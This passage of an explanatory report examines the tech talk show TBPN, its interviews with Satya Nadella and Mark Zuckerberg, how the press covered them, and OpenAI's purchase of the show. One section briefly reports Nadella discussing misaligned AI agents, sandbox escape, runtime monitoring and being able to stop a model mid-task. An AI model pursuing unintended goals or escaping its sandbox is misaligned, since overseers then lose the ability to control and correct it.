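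Asked how much of this infrastructure Microsoft wanted to own, Nadella said the company used to build most of its data centres because nobody else was building on that scale. Now it could lease more of them, and the builders would compete for its business. A host interrupted his point about lease prices, but he had made it to Patel earlier in the year, saying that he expected companies and countries to overbuild and was "thrilled" to be leasing a lot of capacity in 2027 and 2028 because prices would fall.

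One host asked whether Nadella cared more about returns than others who were "throwing around big numbers", some of whom had effectively said they only cared about winning. Nadella replied that this works as long as somebody else keeps handing over the billions, "but at some point, that party ends". He added that short-sightedness doesn't help during a big change in technology either, and gave Microsoft's early bet on OpenAI as his example.

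The TBPN hosts moved on to Nadella's view of the next decade. A week later, in *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, asked him what Microsoft had lost by being cautious. It had paused some construction and let go of sites that competitors then took. SemiAnalysis had once forecast that Microsoft would have 12 or 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028 and now expected about nine and a half. Nadella said Microsoft could build ahead of demand, but not wildly so, and that he didn't want to fill its data centres with work for a single customer or get stuck with too many chips of one generation.

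He said of the labs' very high revenue forecasts that an independent company trying to raise money has to "put some numbers out there", which is probably the closest he came to saying whose party he had in mind.

### The same men with a different interviewer

Dwarkesh Patel's interviews with Zuckerberg and Nadella give some idea of how much TBPN's questions shaped their answers. Each interview ran for over an hour, and Patel asked both men about the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI able to do AI research would improve itself faster and faster.

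In the spring 2025 interview *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, Patel described millions of AI engineers doing years of research in weeks or months. Zuckerberg called the argument "pretty compelling" and said it was one reason Meta was building its own coding agents. Patel then asked why Meta bothered with personal assistants if it could get to superintelligence first and sort out everything else later.

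Zuckerberg answered that he disagreed with the fast-takeoff view because physical infrastructure takes time to build. A gigawatt data centre needs chips, networking, a building, permits and energy. He also gave the example of Meta's advertising team, which already had more good ideas than it could test. A reliable test needs hundreds of thousands or millions of users, so an AI that produced more ideas wouldn't help unless its ideas were better than the best human ones. This is a serious argument, and METR's later finding doesn't refute it. Research that goes twice as fast could be the start of an explosion, or roughly the most AI can add before chips and experiments limit progress.

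None of this came up at Meta Connect, although Coogan asked what personal superintelligence meant in the longer term. His example of the watch probably made an answer about products more likely. Patel had also questioned Zuckerberg about the glasses. At a demonstration, Patel had seen short videos scrolling past at the edge of his vision while he sat at a breakfast table, and he worried that people would end up "reward-hacked by our technology". Zuckerberg said that the demonstration was only meant to show multitasking, and that nobody would want things competing for their attention in the corner of their vision. On TBPN he described the AI's suggestions appearing in that same corner. The two answers are compatible if the AI interrupts rarely and usefully, but a company that sells advertising may find it hard to limit interruptions in that way.

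The contrast is smaller for Nadella, who gave both interviewers nearly the same view of AGI. When Patel suggested that a model learning every job in the economy could set off something like an intelligence explosion, Nadella answered in terms of competition. He said a single model that saw all the data would be "game set match", but he expected customers in different countries and industries to keep using several. Patel had partly invited that answer by asking what would happen to Microsoft if another company owned the leading model. In the same conversation, a week after telling TBPN to forget general intelligence for now, Nadella promised to build a "world-class superintelligence team".

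TBPN's hosts asked Nadella roughly sixteen questions, none of them about safety. One host read out a clause giving Microsoft access to models built after AGI "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the hosts did not ask what those guardrails were.

Patel had asked early in 2025 how Nadella planned to handle swarms of AI agents that might be misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. Nadella said Microsoft should set aside compute for alignment work, monitor agents while they run, and accept liability for what they do. He wanted guarantees that an agent couldn't leave its sandbox. Patel objected that models with web search were already outside it, and Nadella answered that developers could still control where an agent's code ran. He also said takeoff "may be a real problem", but the courts would become a problem first, because no society would let a person escape blame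 by saying the AI did it.

By October 2026, Nadella had made the point about control more forcefully. The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* reports his argument that an advanced model is like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's influence, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. He already held an early version of this view when TBPN interviewed him, so he could probably have given the hosts a decent answer if they had asked about control. The question would have fit the conversation, because he spent part of it describing Agent HQ, a new GitHub product for running several coding agents at once.

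## What the press repeated, and the dispute over the show's independence

Other outlets covering Nadella's interview mainly repeated a story about Bill Gates and remarks about Xbox, and paid much less attention to his answer about AGI.

### The Gates story and the Xbox remarks

Nadella recalled that Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI had looked risky in 2019, when OpenAI was a non-profit. "I think Bill even said, 'Yeah, you're going to burn this billion dollars,'" he told the hosts. The news app Inshorts carried the line the next day in Ranganath's *Bill Gates initially advised against investing in OpenAI* (2025). The financial news site Benzinga added Nadella's recollection that Elon Musk had once emailed him to ask for Azure credits, and the investing platform Longport reposted the story.

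Fortune published Quiroz-Gutierrez's (2025) article on the anecdote, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, two days after the interview and an updated version the following February. In the update, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) added that OpenAI had lifted Microsoft's net income by $7.6 billion, which made Gates's warning look even more mistaken.

The first version of Fortune's article called the show "TPBN". Business Chief's *Why Bill Gates Warned Microsoft’s CEO Over OpenAI Investment* has the same misspelling and also describes the show as a YouTube channel, so its writer probably relied on Fortune rather than the interview.

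Some of the headlines were stronger than Nadella's account. Ranganath wrote that Gates had advised against the investment, and Windows Central went further with *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates almost nuked Microsoft's partnership*. But Nadella had said "I think", and added that it wasn't hard to convince anyone at Microsoft that the field was important. Gates may have made one sceptical remark without trying to stop the investment. TBPN left the line out of *Diet TBPN*, so the show's editors probably didn't expect it to be so popular.

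The press did repeat Nadella's comments on gaming. He wanted Microsoft's games on every platform, said good profit margins pay for innovation, and argued that gaming's real competition is short-form video. VGC's *Microsoft’s CEO agrees Xbox’s competition isn’t other gaming platforms, it’s TikTok* included a transcription of the remarks, so other games sites didn't have to make their own. PCGamesInsider.biz credited both TBPN and VGC in *Microsoft's Nadella says he wants to "revisit" the "conventional wisdom"*.

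The timing helped Nadella's answer get coverage, since Microsoft had just announced a Halo game for Sony's PlayStation 5 and Matt Booty, the head of Xbox Game Studios, had recently told the New York Times much the same thing about TikTok. Kotaku treated the answer as confirmation of Xbox's new "marching orders". GamingBolt's *Microsoft CEO Wants to Bring Games Everywhere Like Office, Revisit PC-Console Dichotomy* reported an objection from Mike Ybarra, a former Microsoft executive, who didn't think games really compete with short videos. Wccftech's *Microsoft CEO* and Thurrott, a site about Microsoft, covered the remarks too.

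| Outlet | Date | What it used | Credit to the show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inshorts (Ranganath) | 29 October 2025 | Gates | None |
| Benzinga, on Longport | 29 October 2025 | Gates, Musk's email | "The TBPN Show" |
| Fortune (Quiroz-Gutierrez) | 30 October 2025, updated 21 February 2026 | Gates | "TPBN", later corrected |
| Windows Central | Soon after the interview | Gates | "TPBN podcast" |
| Business Chief | Soon after the interview | Gates | "TPBN" |
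| VGC | Same week as the interview | Gaming and short video | TBPN |
| PCGamesInsider.biz | Soon after the interview | Consoles and PCs | TBPN, through VGC |
| GamingBolt | Same week as the interview | Gaming strategy | TBPN, in a journalist's post |
| Wccftech | Soon after the interview | Gaming and short video | TBPN |
| Thurrott | Soon after the interview | Gaming strategy | TBPN, with a pointer to the video |

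### What happened to the AGI answer

Fortune and Windows Central explained the new agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, but neither mentioned Nadella's comments about AGI or his warning that the easy money would end. Thurrott said the full interview also covered AGI but gave no details.

This isn't very surprising, because the Gates story fits in a sentence and has two famous people, a round number and a prediction that turned out wrong. Nadella's view of AGI is hard to follow without an explanation of jagged intelligence and nines of reliability. The hosts also hadn't asked about safety, so reporters had no answer on it to repeat.

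Nadella's views on AGI reached people who worry about AI risk through Dwarkesh Patel's show rather than TBPN. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, drew on his second interview with Patel and compared it with the first. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members work on AI safety.) This was probably mostly because Patel asked about AGI at much greater length than TBPN did. Patel's transcripts are also much easier to quote than TBPN's, which may have helped.

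The same pattern may not hold for guests other than Nadella. Altman's reply to Anthropic, for example, was part of a public quarrel between rivals, which is easier to report than a theory of intelligence.

Articles are also a poor measure of how far a remark travelled, because search engines find text, and clips on X and YouTube leave little of it. In March 2026 Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive of Uber, announced his company's new name and plans on TBPN. The Ankler's *The Live Show Silicon Valley Can’t Quit* reported that Bloomberg, the Los Angeles Times and CNBC quickly covered the interview, and that clips were spreading on every major social platform. The hosts told The Ankler that they consider the live broadcast only the top of their "content funnel". Nadella's AGI answer may therefore have reached many more people than the articles suggest, though probably in clips of a minute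 or less.

### How friendly the show is

The New York Times has called TBPN "Silicon Valley's newest obsession", a phrase that both the show and OpenAI have used to promote it. Mike Isaac profiled the hosts for the paper in October 2025. Julia Black's January 2026 profile in Vanity Fair is the most detailed account of their access and tone.

Black (2026) wrote in *O Tech Bros, Where Art Thou?* that on the day GPT-5 launched, OpenAI's executives gave the hosts the sort of exclusive interviews that technology journalists spend years begging for. Both hosts had made money selling companies and investing in start-ups, and they exchanged texts with much of the industry. Black thought the show treated its conflicts of interest as part of its appeal.

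Black also found that the show could offer "a soft landing" to friends in trouble. After floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, false rumours blamed a cloud-seeding company founded by Augustus Doricko, a friend of the hosts, and they had him on the show. The interview was arguably a public service, since the rumours were false, but it shows that the hosts' friends can get airtime quickly.

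The hosts had once spent 40 minutes picking apart an article Black wrote about Christianity in the technology industry, and Hays had said on air that she lacked the "literary chops" for groundbreaking work. He later phoned her to make peace and compared their rivalry to professional wrestling. So the hosts can be harsh, at least towards a journalist who has criticised people they know.

Hays told Black that the show aimed to be the "Switzerland of technology", with competing companies often on the same episode. Its booking of Altman and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas on the same afternoon in February fits that description. He and Coogan had started the show partly to counter the negativity of traditional technology journalism, and he saw their commentary as building on other people's reporting.

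By November 2025 Hays was also worried about a reputation for applauding everything. He said the hosts felt responsible for calling out "the big players", including their own guests, and Black noted that they were talking more about psychosis linked to chatbots and jobs lost to AI. But it is easier to discuss a problem in the show's first hour than to raise it with the head of the company responsible. When Altman himself brought up people's relationships with chatbots in the February interview, the hosts moved on.

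In July 2026, Coogan told the journalist Eric Newcomer on Newcomer Pod that the show's tone was friendly because the hosts had been entrepreneurs, knew how hard it was, and wanted to put out "positivity". They made fun of a weak pitch rather than attacking it. He compared the show to the part of ESPN that puts sports news in context, rather than the part that gets scoops.

This is a reasonable way to treat the founder of a young company, but it is harder to justify for Altman, Zuckerberg or Nadella, who don't need encouragement and whose decisions affect people who will never watch the show.

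Coogan also acknowledged that the hosts sometimes "got their news done" with a guest when he could have learned much more in a longer conversation. He would like some guests to give him a short lecture on their field, but the show doesn't always have time. The lack of time probably explains some of the missing follow-up questions better than friendliness does, although Nadella and Altman each had more than half an hour.

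### The sale to OpenAI

Hays told Black that the hosts had met most of the big television networks and had no plans to sell. "I can't imagine any acquisition scenario that doesn't make the content worse," he said. On 2 April 2026, less than three months after Vanity Fair published the profile, OpenAI announced that it had bought the show.

Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, gave the reasons in a message to staff that OpenAI (2026) published. She wrote that the standard communications playbook didn't suit a company driving such a large technological shift, and that OpenAI had a responsibility to help create a space for "constructive conversation" about AI. She also wanted the hosts' help with communications and marketing outside the show. Hays said in the same announcement that TBPN had sometimes criticized the industry, but OpenAI's openness to feedback had impressed him.

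The companies did not disclose the price. Drop Media's *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN to expand AI industry dialogue* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that it was in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Newcomer suggested it was about $200 million, and Coogan declined to comment.

Simo promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. Coogan told Newcomer the agreement had a "big editorial independence clause where they can't tell us anything". Neither quoted the clause. On the day of the sale, Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported Coogan's argument that a live show has nothing for anyone to review before it airs. Altman posted that he didn't expect the hosts to go any easier on OpenAI.

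Even if the clause works exactly as Coogan describes and stops OpenAI from giving orders, the hosts still have reasons to please their owner. TBPN reports to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. After the broadcast ends at 2 pm, the hosts are available to work on OpenAI's marketing, now mostly for Codex and for business customers. Coogan said the show talks to the heads of large companies "all day long", and that helping OpenAI win their business would completely justify the purchase. The hosts may therefore interview chief executives and later help OpenAI sell to them.

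Axios doubted that OpenAI's competitors would keep appearing on the show, and thought it might turn into conversations with OpenAI's partners and investors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepted the worry about a conflict of interest but argued that it missed the more important point that OpenAI would now be closer to where people form their opinions. Other technology companies have also moved into media. The trading app Robinhood launched a media business called Sherwood in 2023, and UnHerd reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was backing a rival live show, MTS.

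Newcomer raised a more practical objection with Coogan, that praise is worth more to a company when it isn't paying for it. Coogan recognised this as the view of Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, and called it "a good one". He replied that the benefits of working together should outweigh the drawbacks, and accepted that people would always wonder whether his opinions about OpenAI were independent. His reply addresses whether OpenAI got a good deal, but it doesn't help viewers decide how far to trust the show.

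### What the timing settles

The interviews with Zuckerberg, Nadella and OpenAI's leaders all took place before OpenAI bought the show, so OpenAI could not have shaped them as its owner. The hosts were also about as gentle with Meta and Microsoft, which never bought it, as they were with OpenAI. OpenAI's ownership is therefore a poor explanation for the questions the hosts left out.

Altman's February interview is the least clear case, because it came eight weeks before the announcement. Coogan and Simo did not say when talks began. If the talks were already under way, the hosts had a large financial reason not to annoy Altman.

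Coogan's account suggests that the hosts' friendliness towards OpenAI came first and helped bring about the sale. When Newcomer asked how the deal came about, Coogan began with the hosts' delight that ChatGPT would carry adverts, at a time when many people were criticising OpenAI. The hosts already agreed with the strategy, so they asked OpenAI's guests how big the advertising business could get instead of whether it was a bad idea. Coogan thought this made for a "more elevated discussion". The discussion may have been better informed about business, but this approach also meant that the main objection to the policy got little attention.

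### Coverage since the sale

There is little evidence on how the show has changed. Axios cited a Wall Street Journal report that TBPN's advertising business would wind down. But by July about ten sponsors had returned, including Ramp, and the show was also running adverts for Codex. Coogan said the break had given sponsors time to see whether the show was still independent.

When the news is about OpenAI, the hosts often bring in an outsider. During a trial involving OpenAI soon after the deal closed, they invited Isaac, who had profiled them for the Times. This is a good habit, though the hosts still decide whom to invite and what to ask. Newcomer wondered whether they remind viewers often enough that OpenAI owns the show. Coogan said they had done so on air, and that viewers had responded, in effect, that they already knew. Regular viewers probably do know, but someone who sees a one-minute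 clip is less likely to.

The hosts have kept criticising OpenAI's rivals. TBPN's *Zuck’s AI Vision, Celebs Are Dating Private Equity Guys* (2026), from August 2026, covered a 6,500-word post by Zuckerberg. According to a summary of the episode, the hosts found Meta's AI strategy unfocused and questioned whether people could trust him to lead in AI. OpenAI would have no reason to object to this criticism, so it doesn't test the clause. Equally tough criticism of a weak OpenAI product would be much better evidence of the show's independence.

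On whether rivals still appear on the show, Coogan mentioned inviting the makers of Kimi, a Chinese AI model, and interviewing the head of Ideogram, an image-generation company. Neither competes with OpenAI as directly as Anthropic, Google or xAI do. As of July, Musk, who runs xAI, had never been on the show, even before the sale, so his absence can't be blamed on the new owner.
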